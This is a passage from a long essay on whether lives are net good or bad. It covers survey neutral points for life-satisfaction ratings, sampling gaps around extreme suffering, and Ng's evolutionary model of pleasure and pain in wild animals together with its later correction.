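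The people missing from these samples may not all feel terrible. Kahneman and Krueger describe an experience-sampling study of patients with kidney failure who depended on dialysis. Their average mood during the day did not differ significantly from that of a matched comparison group. However, patients who can answer questions several times a day are probably not the sickest, and the result may not apply to illnesses that involve constant pain.

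One month is about a tenth of 1% of a 73-year life. If the rest of that life contained 81% pleasant and 19% unpleasant time, all equally intense, the suffering in an agonising final month would have to be more than 500 times as intense as ordinary pleasure to outweigh the net pleasure in the rest. People who think that no amount of happiness can offset extreme suffering would reject this calculation, and for them the unmeasured final month could matter more than everything the researchers measured.

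Extreme suffering is hard to sample even among people who take part. If it is 10,000 times as intense as ordinary pleasure, the sort of ratio Bentham's Bulldog proposes, 28 minutes of it would cancel out all the pleasant time in an average American's year. Someone who answered 52 random prompts during that year would have only about a 1 in 240 chance of reporting any of it. Pooling thousands of people's answers would solve that problem, but a person in agony is unlikely to answer a prompt. Even if they did, the worst answer they could give on Killingsworth's scale was "very bad".

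An online pilot survey of 485 people, run from September 2024 to March 2025, illustrates how moment-to-moment measures can miss extreme pain. The organisers recruited some participants through patient groups, including people with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of excruciating pain around one eye that patients often rate 10 out of 10. But only one person rated their current physical pain as a 10, and that person didn't have cluster headaches. Patients presumably waited until an attack was over to fill in the form.

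The survey also asked people how much time they had spent in extreme suffering over a year. The 45 people with cluster headaches who gave usable answers estimated 112 days on average. The organisers believe this is far too high, probably because people counted long stretches of time instead of just the peaks. Using typical patterns of attacks, they roughly estimate about 17 days, or some 410 hours. So moment-to-moment reports miss the worst suffering, and people seem to overestimate how long it lasted when they look back.

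Even the lower estimate shows how misleading the U-index could be. A patient who had 410 hours of attacks in a year, and whose other waking hours were all pleasant, would spend only 7% of their waking time in an unpleasant state, compared with 19% for the average American. Yet the attacks would cancel out all the pleasure if they were on average about 13 times as intense.

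## Where a survey scale divides good lives from bad ones

Ratings of life as a whole avoid one weakness of moment-to-moment measures, because a person with cluster headaches can rate their life between attacks. Pollsters also collect these ratings in nearly every country. But a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't show whether a life is good or bad until someone decides which number stands for a life that is neither.

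Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, value each year of life by subtracting the neutral point from the person's rating. In its simplest form, the sum for a whole life is

value of a life = years lived × (average rating − neutral point)

If someone lives for 70 years at 4 out of 10 and the neutral point is 2, their life is worth 70 × (4 − 2) = 140 points. If the neutral point is 5, the same life is worth 70 × (4 − 5) = −70 points.

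Governments can often avoid choosing a neutral point. Raising 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year adds 200 points wherever the neutral point lies. The choice matters when a policy adds years of life. Letting 100 people live another year at 6 adds 600 points if the neutral point is 0, but only 100 if it is 5. Settling another planet consists entirely of adding years of life, so its value always depends on the neutral point.

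The neutral point is easy to confuse with the zero point, which on a satisfaction scale is where a person is equally satisfied and dissatisfied. If welfare were simply satisfaction, we would expect the two to coincide. The Happier Lives Institute asked people in Britain about both in a pilot survey and got very different answers. Of the 128 people asked where they would be if they were equally satisfied and dissatisfied, 69.5% chose 5, and the average was 5.30. Of the 79 people asked at what level their life would stop being worth living, ignoring its effects on others, 48% chose 0 and 22% chose 1, and the average was 1.26.

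### Eight estimates

On 3 September 2026, Dupret and Plant published a list of these two results and six others. MacAskill relied on Peasgood's unpublished British study, which asked people how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest at a higher level, a method called time trade-off. The research organisation IDinsight surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya, Moss ran two surveys for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Jamison and colleagues have a larger survey awaiting publication.

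| Study | What people had to judge | Sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | Where on the ladder life becomes worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Happier Lives Institute | When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
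| Moss | When they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Jamison | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Happier Lives Institute | Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Moss | The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Neither figure is very reliable. The 5.30 is really an estimate of the zero point, and without it the simple average falls to 2.47. If we also leave out the 6.05, which comes from a question about what is acceptable, the average falls to 1.87. Weighting by sample size doesn't help much, because Jamison's two results then make up 88% of the total weight.

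### Why questions about death give lower answers

People may not think that satisfaction is what makes life worth living. Someone who has failed at everything they hoped to achieve could rate their life satisfaction 2 and still enjoy their meals, friends and garden. A hedonist would call that a good life. Dupret and Plant suggest that 2 on a satisfaction scale may be roughly where people expect to be neither happy nor unhappy. If so, 2 for satisfaction and 5 for happiness could describe the same life, and no single neutral point would suit every scale.

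Those who think welfare is life satisfaction can explain the gap in another way, though hedonists can't accept it. On the life satisfaction view, people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, so a person could coherently be dissatisfied with their life and still judge it worth having.

Other explanations make the low answers less trustworthy. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that people may imagine a bad patch rather than a lifetime at that level, or fail to ignore the effects on their families. They may also feel it is wrong to say a human life isn't worth living. The question is also hard. In an earlier trial with 24 people, many gave neutral points so high that the researchers simplified the survey and started again.

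Moss's 6.05 is high for a different reason. People can find a year of mediocre life unacceptable without thinking they would be better off dead. When Moss asked about being alive rather than dead, the answer was 2.49. Both questions also used a scale that combined pain, suffering and unhappiness at one end, and pleasure and happiness at the other.

Dupret and Plant find it hard to defend any particular neutral point. A neutral point of 0 implies that nobody can have a bad life, even in constant agony. A neutral point of 5 implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of a substantial number of people worldwide, which they consider a reason to think 5 is too high. That worry is natural for someone deciding which charities to fund, but someone asking whether most lives are good can't use it to reject 5, because that would assume the answer.

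### How many lives fall below the line

In a model of the world's ratings for 2020, covering countries with 95% of the population, the average is 5.14 out of 10. The table shows how much the results depend on the neutral point. The lowest neutral point, 0.95, is a compromise between the estimate for Ghana and Kenya and MacAskill's range of 1 to 2 for Britain. The last column gives the break-even weight, which is the number of times more heavily each point below neutral must be weighted than each point above it for the total to be zero. It corresponds to w, the weight on suffering in the earlier formula.

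| Neutral point | People below it | World average minus neutral point | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% | +4.19 | over 100 |
| 2 | 15% | +3.14 | 23 |
| 2.82 | 22% | +2.32 | 9 |
| 5 | 47% | +0.14 | 1.1 |
| 6.05 | 60% | −0.91 | total already negative |

In a world of eight billion people, about 500 million would have bad lives according to the top row of the table, and 4.8 billion according to the bottom row. MacAskill's estimate that 5% to 10% of people have bad lives fits a neutral point below 1.5. If points below neutral count three times as much as points above it, the total is still well above zero with a neutral point of 2.82, but negative with a neutral point of 5.

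The model may put too many people near the bottom of the scale. In the figures MacAskill used, only about 10% of people choose 0, 1 or 2, so a neutral point of 2.82 would put about 10% of people below it instead of 22%. The ratings also come from a question about a ladder, where 10 is the best possible life for the person answering and 0 the worst. Most of the neutral-point studies used other scales, so applying their neutral points to these ratings is a rough approximation.

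More recent ratings give a similar picture. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) rank 147 countries by average ladder rating from 2023 to 2025. The averages run from 1.45 in Afghanistan to 7.76 in Finland, and their unweighted mean is about 5.65. Only Afghanistan is below 2.82, but 46 countries are below 5, including India at 4.54, and 82 are below 6.05. China is just above that, at 6.07.

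Afghan women average 1.26, exactly the level at which the British participants, on average, said life would stop being worth living. In other countries, the national average doesn't show how badly off some people are. Sierra Leone's average of 3.25 is above most of the estimates, but many people there must be well below 3.25.

Helliwell and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder covers both misery and bliss, but they prefer to think about how full lives are rather than how empty. This is a sensible way to read a ranking, because a ranking doesn't need a neutral point.

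### Sidgwick's test and Dasgupta's reply

Philosophers have also tried to define the neutral point without a survey. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a person's welfare is at zero when they are indifferent between killing themselves and continuing to live. By this test, the vast majority of people have good lives, because they choose to go on living.

The economist Partha Dasgupta objects that people have many reasons to avoid suicide besides enjoying their lives. They may fear a painful and lonely death, believe their religion forbids suicide, or feel they would be betraying their families. Evolution has also made them deeply resistant to it, much as Tomasik argues that evolution gives animals a drive to survive however they feel. Someone who is indifferent between living and dying despite all this must already be well below zero.

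An experiment with 300 people in Britain suggests how strong this resistance could be. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues described a person who is physically unable to work, struggles to pay the bills, can't visit family or friends and always feels lonely. The median rating for this life was 2 out of 10. Another person, who dislikes their badly paid job and often feels lonely, got 4.

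Participants then imagined a medical decision. They could accept the first life for certain, or take a gamble that would give them either the second life or death. The median participant accepted a 1-in-5 chance of death but refused a 1-in-2 chance.

If death is worth zero, these choices imply that the life rated 2 is worth between 50% and 80% as much as the life rated 4. If value also rises evenly with the rating, a ratio of 50% puts the neutral point at 0, and a ratio of 80% puts it at −6, far below the bottom of the scale. Dasgupta could reply that the participants chose as they did to avoid death, not because they judged the lonely life good. But about a third of them accepted a 1-in-2 chance of death to escape it, which puts their neutral point at 0 or higher.

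If dread of death lowers the survey answers, asking about non-existence instead of dying should raise them. In Jamison's survey, the figure was only slightly higher for non-existence (2.54) than for dying (2.39). But those questions asked which policies people would support, and people may have treated being saved from non-existence as another way of being saved from death.

The philosopher John Broome thinks it makes no sense to compare a person's welfare with what it would be if they didn't exist, because someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero. Some economists avoid this problem by defining a neutral life as one that is as good as a life without any experiences, such as one spent in a permanent coma. A survey could then ask people whether they would rather spend next year at 3 out of 10 or unconscious, so that they don't have to imagine dying.

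### The creation test

Dasgupta's own proposal sets zero at the worst life we would be willing to create, thinking only of the new person's welfare. The philosopher Clark Wolf has a similar test. This approach keeps the fear of death from affecting the answer, and it probably gives a higher neutral point than Sidgwick's. Many people who would keep living at 2 out of 10 would presumably hesitate to create a child who would spend a lifetime at that level.

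The philosopher Christopher Cowie argues that the test is circular. To decide whether to create the lonely person for their own sake, we would naturally ask whether their life would be good for them, which is what we were using the test to find out.

A defender could answer that we can react to a description of a life without first working out its value. That would avoid the circularity, but our reactions would also depend on our views on having children. Someone who accepts Benatar's asymmetry would refuse to create even a very happy person whose life included some pain. Their answers would put the neutral point near the top of the scale, though they might agree with everyone else about how good each life was for the person living it.

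The neutral point also affects how repugnant the repugnant conclusion is. Dasgupta explains in *Birth and Death* that the ideal standard of living for a classical utilitarian falls as aversion to risk and inequality grows, and in the limit reaches Sidgwick's "hedonistic zero". An ideal settlement could therefore be an enormous population living just above the neutral point. If that point is 0.56, the settlers would be worse off than the average person in Afghanistan. If it is 6.05, they would be about as well off as the average person in China or South Korea, and many people would find that acceptable.

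### Whether people use the scale in the same way

A single neutral point makes sense only if people mean roughly the same thing by the same number. The Happier Lives Institute asked participants what they took the ends of the scale to mean. For 34%, a 10 meant the most satisfied any human could be, while for 42% it meant the most satisfied they personally could be. The bottom of the scale meant the least satisfied any human could be for 48%, and the least satisfied they personally could be for 34%.

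People read the scale differently, which could explain some of the disagreement about the neutral point. If 0 is the worst life any human could have, a bad life could score well above 0. If 0 is the worst that a healthy person in a rich country expects to happen to them, there may be no bad lives above 0. But people who read the scale differently gave their own lives similar ratings on average, although the sample was too small to be sure.

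Comparisons between countries are more worrying. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares three international surveys that use the ladder, a life-satisfaction question or both. The Global Flourishing Study asked the same people both questions in 22 countries. Egypt ranked near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, and the two rankings correlated at only about 0.6. In the Gallup World Poll the correlation was 0.92, so question wording can't fully explain the mismatch.

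Even the same question gave different results in different surveys. African countries scored 1.8 points higher for life satisfaction in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup World Poll. With that gap, a country that scored 4.5 in the Gallup poll would score 6.3 in the World Values Survey. The average life there would count as bad in the first survey and good in the second if the neutral point were 5, but good in both if it were 2.

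The factors associated with higher ratings were more consistent than the rankings. This fits the OECD's (2025) guidelines for national statistics offices, which conclude that such data are meaningful for policy despite a well-known critique by the economists Bond and Lang. A government that wants to know whether unemployment lowers satisfaction can tolerate some inconsistency about where the scale begins, but someone who wants to know whether lives are good on balance can tolerate much less.

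### Whether each step is the same size

Adding up ratings also requires that the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 8 to 9. (The share of people below the neutral point doesn't depend on this, because it only requires knowing which side of the line each person is on.)

Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the assumption directly in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). In April 2026, they asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their lives, then place the scale's numbers along a line to show the spacing they had in mind when answering. On a measure where 0 means perfectly even spacing and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale, the average among those who passed the checks was 0.174 after adjustments. The numbers started in random positions, which would have scored about 0.3 if no one had moved them. People's spacing was therefore much more even than the random starting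 positions, but not perfectly even.

Behaviour provides some further support. Earlier research found that people's likelihood of leaving a job or a home changes fairly steadily with how satisfied they say they are with it. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, add that when people answer the same question twice, their answers vary by similar amounts at all points on the scale.

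Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-analysed dozens of published papers to see how much mildly uneven steps would matter. Such steps usually didn't change whether something was associated with higher or lower wellbeing, but they could greatly change how large one effect was compared with another. This is a problem for adding up lives, which involves comparing the shortfall below the line with the surplus above it. How serious the problem is depends on the neutral point. With a neutral point of 2.82, the steps below the line would have to be about nine times as large as those above it to cancel the surplus, which seems far more uneven than the spacing people reported. With a neutral point of 5, they would have to be only 14% larger.

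Cooper and colleagues point out that steps that feel equal might not be equally valuable. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 people in Britain how important it is to help someone move up by one point from different starting levels. The median respondent thought moving someone from 2 to 3 was about twice as important as moving someone from 9 to 10. The gambles in Cooper's experiment imply a much larger difference, with going from 8 to 10 worth at most about 13% as much as going from 2 to 4, compared with over 50% in the survey.

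Layard and Oparina summarise their results by adding up the square roots of everyone's ratings. That is a reasonable way to set priorities among existing people, but it would be a mistake to use it for new lives. The square root of any positive number is positive, so the formula would count each extra person as an improvement, even if they spent their whole life at 1 out of 10. Layard and Oparina also didn't ask about steps below 2, because only about 1% of people in Britain rate their lives that low and others find such lives hard to imagine.

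### Whether people overrate their lives

Benatar thinks people rate their own lives too highly. He points to "Pollyannaism", a tendency towards optimism. People recall good experiences more readily than bad ones, and most believe they are better off than average. They also adapt to misfortunes such as needing a wheelchair, and eventually rate their lives much as they did before. Social pressure could also raise the ratings, since few people want to tell an interviewer that their life is bad.

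Relying on memory weakens these ratings. But believing that you are better off than average is weak evidence that you overrate your own life, because you could be underrating other people's. When Diener and Diener asked people to guess how many Americans were satisfied with their lives, people guessed too low.

Adaptation isn't necessarily a mistake either. If people who start using a wheelchair come to enjoy their days as much as they did before, a hedonist should say their welfare has recovered. The experience-sampling study suggests that this sometimes happens, since the dialysis patients' daily mood was close to that of the comparison group. Adaptation is more troubling on an objective-list theory, because people can get used to having no freedom or education and still be just as deprived of them.

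The size of the bias matters too. If the neutral point is 2, people would have to overrate their lives by more than three points on average for the true world average to fall below it. If the neutral point is 5, overrating them by 0.15 points would be enough. If optimism raised people's ratings and their neutral points equally, it wouldn't change the balance.

The ladder asks people to compare their lives with the best possible life for them, so someone who learns how much better they could be living might give a lower rating without feeling any worse. This may help explain why people who mostly feel good can still give low ratings. India's average rating is below 5, yet only 9% of the Indians in MacAskill's survey reported more suffering than happiness. The sample was unrepresentative, but if the result is roughly right, a hedonist should put the ladder's neutral point well below 5.

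## What evolutionary theory says about the balance of pleasure and pain

Animals cannot rate their own lives, so some economists and philosophers have tried to infer how animals feel from what feelings are for. If pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals survive and breed, natural selection should have influenced how strong each is, and perhaps which predominates. The best-known attempt is the model in Ng's 1995 paper on welfare biology. It seemed to prove that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, but Ng and the economist Zach Groff later found an error in the proof.

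### Why failure should hurt

A simple creature can survive with fixed responses, but it would take far too many resources to give a complex animal one for every situation it might meet. Ng argues that a complex animal does better if it can choose what to do, with pleasure rewarding the choices that help it reproduce and pain punishing those that don't.

That explains why success should feel better than failure, but not why failure should feel bad. An animal would still have a reason to eat if eating felt wonderful and starving felt only mildly pleasant. Ng's answer is that creating the same incentive with both enjoyment and suffering takes fewer resources. Feelings use energy and tissue (the human brain is 2–3% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy), and he assumes that each extra unit of feeling takes more resources than the last. Suppose that the strength of a feeling is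 the square root of the resources an animal devotes to it. Two units of enjoyment for success and none for failure then take 4 units of resources. One unit of enjoyment for success and one unit of suffering for failure create the same gap, but take only 1 + 1 = 2.

The full model has just two outcomes. An animal that reproduces enjoys an amount E, at a cost of C<sub>E</sub>. An animal that fails to reproduce suffers an amount S, at a cost of C<sub>S</sub>. For each success there are n failures. Ng assumes that natural selection makes the gap between success and failure, E + S, as large as possible for a fixed total cost:

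C<sub>E</sub> + nC<sub>S</sub> = constant

The gap is largest when

nE′(C<sub>E</sub>) = S′(C<sub>S</sub>)

Here E′ and S′ are the amounts of extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. Increasing enjoyment takes one unit, for the one successful animal, while increasing suffering takes a unit for each of the n failing animals, so a unit spent on suffering is worthwhile only if it produces n times as much feeling. Since returns diminish, that is true only when C<sub>S</sub> is small. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys, and the difference grows with n. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species, because animals that are more likely to fail suffer less from failure, relative to what they would have enjoyed.

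Even so, he concluded that the total suffering of the failures, nS, exceeds the enjoyment of the success, E, whenever n is more than 1. He called this the Buddhist premise. It seemed to need only two assumptions, that returns diminish and that suffering and enjoyment take about equal resources to produce. Both are plausible, and n is in the thousands for many fish.

### The error in the proof

The equation for the largest gap is correct, but Ng made a mistake in the last step, when he compared the two totals by looking at a graph. He wrote that with two failures per success, it was "easy to see" that the failures together suffer more than the success enjoys. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) showed that this is false for many curves that satisfy his assumptions.

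Suppose that the strength of any feeling is its cost to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. The lower a is, the faster returns diminish. The equation for the largest gap becomes

n × aC<sub>E</sub><sup>a−1</sup> = aC<sub>S</sub><sup>a−1</sup>

which rearranges to

C<sub>S</sub> ÷ C<sub>E</sub> = n<sup>−1/(1−a)</sup>

Raising both sides to the power a gives the suffering of one failure compared with the enjoyment of one success:

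S ÷ E = n<sup>−a/(1−a)</sup>

Multiplying by n gives total suffering compared with total enjoyment:

nS ÷ E = n<sup>(1−2a)/(1−a)</sup>

This is more than 1 if a is below 1/2 and less than 1 if a is above 1/2. If two offspring fail for each one that succeeds and a is 3/4, the combined suffering of the two that fail is only a quarter of the successful one's enjoyment. The table gives the results for larger broods.

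| a | Extra feeling from doubling the resources | One failure's suffering ÷ one success's enjoyment (n = 10) | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment (n = 10) | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 19% | 0.46 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 41% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The last two columns show that a larger brood makes whichever feeling already predominates more dominant, and that feeling isn't always suffering. If a is 3/4, the species with a thousand failures per success has a better balance than the one with ten.

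Groff and Ng also give a condition that works for curves of other shapes. Suffering predominates if the square of the curve, not just the curve itself, has diminishing returns. When the gap is largest, n equals S′ ÷ E′, so the inequality nS > E becomes SS′ > EE′. This means that the square of the curve is rising faster at C<sub>S</sub> than at C<sub>E</sub>. Since C<sub>S</sub> is smaller than C<sub>E</sub>, this is true if the square flattens out as costs rise.

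No one knows whether real feelings meet this condition. Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption, because animals get used to repeated stimuli and extra money matters less to people the more they have. But nobody has measured how much of an animal's resources its feelings use, and Groff and Ng found no evidence about the square of the curve.

### Why more failures can mean less suffering for each

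In a talk about the paper, Groff compared a species in which 50 of every 100 young die shortly after birth with one in which 99 do. The model implies that each of the 99 suffers less than each of the 50, because a capacity for intense suffering is a greater burden when more animals use it.

When a is 1/2, the intensity of a feeling is the square root of the resources used to produce it. Suppose there are ten failures for each success and 110 units of resources to divide among the 11 animals. If each animal used 10 units, the success's enjoyment and each failure's suffering would both be √10, or about 3.2, and the gap between success and failure would be about 6.3. If the success used 100 units and each failure used 1, the enjoyment would be 10 and each failure's suffering would be 1, so the same total resources would produce a gap of 11. On this curve, the ten failures in the second case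 together suffer exactly as much as the success enjoys.

On other curves, the totals depend on how much cutting resources reduces feeling. If returns diminish quickly, an animal with a small fraction of the resources still feels a large fraction of the pain, so the number of failures matters most. If returns diminish slowly, cutting resources removes most of the pain, and total enjoyment exceeds total pain.

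In the life table for the 1,000 hatchlings, each death did the same harm, D, regardless of brood size. If the model is right, D should be smaller in species with larger broods, so multiplying the number of early deaths by a fixed harm overstates the suffering.

Ng's model also complicates one of his proposals for helping wild animals. He imagined a parent with ten young, of which three survive with lives worth +2 and seven die with lives worth −1, for a total of 6 − 7 = −1. If the parent had five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. This would be better for the animals alive at the time, but the model implies that over many generations failure would come to hurt more relative to the enjoyment of success, because a smaller share of the young would fail.

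Groff and Ng think nature seems to fit the model, because animals from very large broods usually live short lives and so have little time to suffer. This is weak support, because dying young limits how long an animal suffers but doesn't show that natural selection has made the suffering less intense.

### Species with more intense experience

To explore the model further, Groff and Ng tried a logarithmic curve:

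feeling = ln(αC + 1)

Here C is the cost and α measures how easily resources turn into feeling. They chose this curve partly because perception often works this way. Someone who can barely tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one can tell 100 centimetres from 110, but not from 101. Life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Groff admitted that inferring the evolutionary cost of pain from either fact takes "huge leaps".

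If M is the average amount of resources per animal, suffering minus enjoyment for the average animal is

ln[(αM + 1)<sup>n−1</sup> × (n + 1)<sup>n−1</sup> ÷ (2<sup>n−1</sup> × n<sup>n</sup>)] ÷ (n + 1)

A positive result means that suffering predominates. The table gives some examples.

| αM | 1 failure per success | 10 failures per success | 100 failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
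| 3 | 0 | +0.44 | +0.64 |

In the first row, going from one failure to ten shifts the balance towards enjoyment, and going from ten to a hundred shifts it to suffering. So even someone who knew that the curve was logarithmic couldn't tell from the death rate alone whether enjoyment or suffering predominates.

The effect of M is more consistent. At low costs the logarithmic curve is nearly straight, so cutting resources removes a lot of pain, but at high costs it is almost flat. As M grows, the balance therefore shifts towards suffering. (When αM is below (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), the formula gives failing animals negative resources, which is impossible. They would presumably feel nothing, and enjoyment would still predominate, though by less than the formula implies.)

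Groff and Ng suggest that M might represent how intense a species' experiences are. If so, suffering would be more likely to predominate in animals with intense experiences than in those with faint ones. That would reverse the usual worry about wild animals, which is mostly about fish larvae and insects. But size is a poor guide to αM, because larger brains may need more resources to produce a feeling, which would make α smaller. Groff also warned against reading much into M.

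### Where the cost argument breaks down

The correction gave some people a reason to be more hopeful about nature. If nearly all the young of a species die, evolution may have made dying less painful for them. Gloor (2026) calls this the "evening out" argument in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* and thinks people have given it too much weight.

This argument is strongest for animals like adult mayflies, which live for a day or two. Their main task is to mate, so they would gain little from learning to protect an injured leg, and intense pain might only distract them. But the argument covers only part of a mayfly's life, because nymphs live much longer than adults and have more reason to avoid injury.

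Sea turtles also lose most of their young, but a turtle that survives can live for another 50 to 80 years, and throughout that time it benefits from pain that teaches it to protect its flippers. Gloor sees no reason why hatchlings should suffer less when birds or crocodiles eat them, since every turtle that breeds was once a hatchling that survived. The argument depends on how useful pain would be to the survivors, not on how many of the others die.

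The turtle example also shows a problem with the model, which counts the energy used by suffering in every animal that fails. A hatchling in a bird's beak has no further use for its energy, so intense pain in its last minute has almost no effect on whether its genes are passed on. Suffering can reduce reproduction in animals that are hurt or hungry and might still recover, and any nerve tissue it requires takes energy for all the young to grow. But these effects create little selection against the pain of dying itself, which is the pain that the argument from early death is mostly about.

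Hunger and fear raise a different difficulty, because they can't fade just because they are common. The pain of a burn teaches an animal to avoid fire, and the animal no longer needs the pain once it has learned. Hunger makes an animal look for food now, and an animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking. Similarly, prey that got used to feeling wary would stop being alert when no predator is in sight. Gloor adds that these feelings should be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because there are many ways for a body to need something and few ways for everything to be right.

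That is a good reason to expect frequent hunger and fear, but a weaker reason to expect them to be severe. Hunger only has to be stronger than the drives that compete with it for the animal's attention, so mild hunger might be enough if the other drives are also mild.

Some suffering does an animal no good. An animal can't groom away a parasite inside its body, and the parasite often benefits from keeping its host alive, so the discomfort can last a long time. Arthritis usually comes after an animal has bred, when natural selection has little power to remove it. Selection would tend to remove chronic bliss, however, because a permanently contented animal would probably stop feeding and watching for danger. Few wild animals live long enough to get arthritis, but in species like the one in the life table, the few that grow old account for most of the total time lived.

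Gloor also doubts that evolution can adjust suffering as precisely as the model requires. Evolution can only modify what an animal has inherited. People have bad backs, for example, because their spines evolved from those of four-legged ancestors. Suffering does not seem to be controlled by a single mechanism either. An animal that felt less fear might take more risks and suffer more injuries.

A counterargument is that animals learn to avoid what hurts and seek out what feels good, so pleasures should recur more often than pains. Gloor raised this point in the discussion of his essay, having learned it from Michael St Jules, who also writes about animal welfare. A commenter replied that many painful situations are hard to avoid, and that an animal may need reminders of how bad they feel. Either effect could be larger, and the balance probably differs between a well-fed predator and a fish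 larva that has never had a chance to learn.

### Whether death matters more than mating

Ng's model treats success and failure as two sides of one incentive. But Carl Shulman (2012) points out in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that a deadly injury deprives an animal of all the offspring it might still have had, while a single mating gives it only a few. This asymmetry may be why the pain of such an injury can be more intense than the pleasure of an orgasm.

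Dying reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than eating one meal increases it. This difference would explain why the worst moments are more extreme than the best ones, even if pain and pleasure take the same resources to produce. It doesn't determine whether pain or pleasure is greater over a lifetime, because an animal dies once but may eat thousands of meals.

The imbalance between pleasure and pain comes from evolution, so Shulman doesn't expect it in artificial minds designed to feel as much pleasure or pain as possible. A commenter objected that pain might be easier to produce in any mind, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that pain accompanies damage in animals because that link helped their ancestors survive, and that a designer needn't copy it.

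### How much the models can establish

Groff has been more cautious about the correction than some people who cite it. In the discussion of his summary, he agreed with Tomasik that such arguments deserve "relatively low epistemic weight". In the summary, he cautioned that suffering may well predominate in nature, and that the paper shows only that it doesn't have to.

The model leaves out most of what happens in a life, including any pleasures of animals that fail and any pains of animals that succeed. Michelle Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative who responded to Groff's talk, raised the case of ants. Nearly all ants are workers that never reproduce, so the model would count almost every ant as failing and suffering, though a worker may spend its life doing exactly what it evolved to do. Graham also said that researchers have too little data to check the model's assumptions or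 predictions, and suggested using models like this to generate hypotheses.

The purpose of feelings is also uncertain. Groff and Ng note that feelings may have evolved to focus an animal's attention. In that case, the balance of pleasure and pain would depend more on how often threats and opportunities arise and less on the ratio of failures to successes. Intense feelings could also harm an animal by distracting it or causing side effects, rather than by using energy, and these harms might not be the same for pleasure and pain.

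The correction removes a proof that suffering predominates, but doesn't show that enjoyment does. Anyone who relied on Ng's proof for that belief should now be much less sure of it. Groff suspects that this includes many people who never read the proof, since later writers often cited Ng's paper or sources that relied on it. Tomasik replied that he had never considered the proof more than an extremely weak argument. The correction doesn't affect his belief about unbearable suffering. It weakens any inference from the number of early deaths to the amount of suffering, but only to the extent that the model's account of costs is right, and the case of the sea turtle suggests that this account is often wrong.

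### Animals in conditions they did not evolve for

All these arguments assume that animals live in roughly the conditions that shaped their feelings. Michael St Jules (2020), in *Changes in conditions are a priori bad for average animal welfare*, argues that we should expect welfare to fall when conditions change. A random change in food supply could help or harm an animal, but an animal whose fur suits the local climate is worse off whether the temperature rises or falls. St Jules could think of no condition for which both an increase and a decrease would be improvements. If there are few or none, random changes do more harm than good on average.

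A commenter objected that when the weather warms, animals that used to be too cold are better off. St Jules replied that the gains are smaller than the losses. For example, if the harm to an animal is the square of how many degrees it is from its ideal temperature, and the weather is 5 degrees too warm half the time and 5 degrees too cold the other half, the average harm is 25. Warming of 2 degrees raises the harm in warm spells from 25 to 49 and lowers the harm in cold spells from 25 to 9, so the average rises to 29.

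Two other objections are harder to answer. First, animals can be well adapted to their environment without feeling good in it. In a place with plenty of food and many predators, the most successful animals might be the most anxious, and a change that removed the predators could make them happier. Second, what harms one species often helps its competitors, and St Jules accepted that this would cancel out some of the effect. St Jules also warned that a personal focus on suffering might have biased the argument, and presented it only as a weak expectation for cases where nothing more specific is known.

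An ecosystem on another planet would be an extreme case, because few animals there would find the temperature, day length, gravity, food and parasites they evolved with unless settlers recreated them all. St Jules's argument implies that the first generations would probably fare worse than the same species do on Earth. The argument applies much less to their distant descendants, which would have had time to adapt, and St Jules sees no reason to expect them to end up worse off than their ancestors. But rapid change tends to favour species with short generations and many young, because they adapt faster. The most successful species on a new planet might therefore be those that lose most of their young.

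## Which animals count, and how much

On a copy of Earth, small animals whose young mostly die would outnumber people by at least millions to one. Their effect on whether the copy was good would depend on whether they feel anything, how strongly, and whether their average moment is pleasant.

### How many animals are alive

There are more than eight billion humans (Daily Maverick, 2025). Farmed fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides each species' tonnage by its typical weight at slaughter, and estimates that farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Rethink Priorities used newer figures of this kind to estimate how many farmed fish, shrimps and insects are alive at any time.

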